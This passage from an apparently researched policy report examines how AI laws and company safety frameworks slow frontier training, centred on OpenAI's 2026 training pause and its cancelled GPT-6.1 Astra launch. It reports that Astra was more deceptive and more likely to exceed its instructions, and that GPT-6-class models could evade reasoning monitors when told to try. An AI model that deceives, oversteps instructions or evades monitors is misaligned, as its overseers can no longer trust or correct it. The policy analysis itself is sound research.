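Rules on release could still slow research by reducing the money available for it. Suppose the example lab earns $500 million a year, about the level at which SB 53 treats it as a large developer, and that, as an upper bound, all of this revenue depends on its newest model. A law that delayed the release by three months would cost the lab $125 million, more than 40% of the $300 million it might spend on computing for a training run.

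The effect is probably much smaller in practice. Few of the laws in the table delay a release by months, with China's filing the clearest exception. California accepts a transparency report on the day of the launch, and a developer can do most of the EU's required assessment while it is still improving the model. A delay would also affect a start-up less if it were funded by investors who were willing to wait.

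Governments can also slow a release without a law. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request concerned who could use a finished model, though OpenAI's researchers could presumably keep using it.

Delaying a release might even help research for a while. The lab can run experiments on chips that would otherwise have served customers, and it has its best model to itself for longer. A rule that holds back a release without limiting internal use could therefore widen the gap that critics worry about.

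Compliance also takes staff time, which may be a better measure of the burden than money. The highest estimate mentioned earlier, €400,000 for each AI system, is less than 0.2% of the example lab's computing bill, although it was not made with frontier models in mind. But the people best able to write a risk assessment are often the people who would otherwise be testing the model, and a company cannot quickly hire more of them. Compliance therefore takes time mainly from safety work, and could make research less careful without slowing it down.

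The clearest cases of a law changing a training plan come from data protection. Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts after the Irish authority intervened, and X permanently stopped using certain posts for training. Both disputes were about whose posts a company could train on, and neither limited how capable the resulting model could be.

### Training that OpenAI stopped by its own rules

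OpenAI stopped some frontier training over safety in 2026, citing its own policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". The AI laws mostly lack this kind of trigger, which depends on what a model can do and applies even if the model is never sold.

In early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development, as the framework required, and voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident as another reason for tightening the company's safeguards.

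OpenAI's pause was limited. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Smaller work then continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after setting new security requirements, but some small experimental runs stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

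A month later, on 28 September, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

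Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that a private company should not have to make it. OpenAI had a developer conference the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. A rival might not accept that kind of loss. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

An official who could block only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have dealt with the risk to customers, but would not have affected the training or changed much inside the company. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared in the chart of its models that the company published eight weeks later.

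Company rules are also easier to change than laws. Axios notes that Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause in February 2026. SB 53 was supposed to help by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is tied to legal computing thresholds, is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which the company says can go beyond its legal duties. If the promise to pause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, breaking it might not violate SB 53, though California could still argue that the company had misled the public.

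The pauses may not have been purely voluntary, though. A company that expects lawsuits and new legislation has good reasons to act before anyone forces it to, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much those reasons influenced the decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now goes further than the law, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's guidelines are at an early stage, and it admits that AI cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Some of its safeguards also have known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* found that models of this class, when testers told them to try, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. A regulator who received such safety documentation would need the skill to question it and the authority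 to keep the run on hold while doing so.
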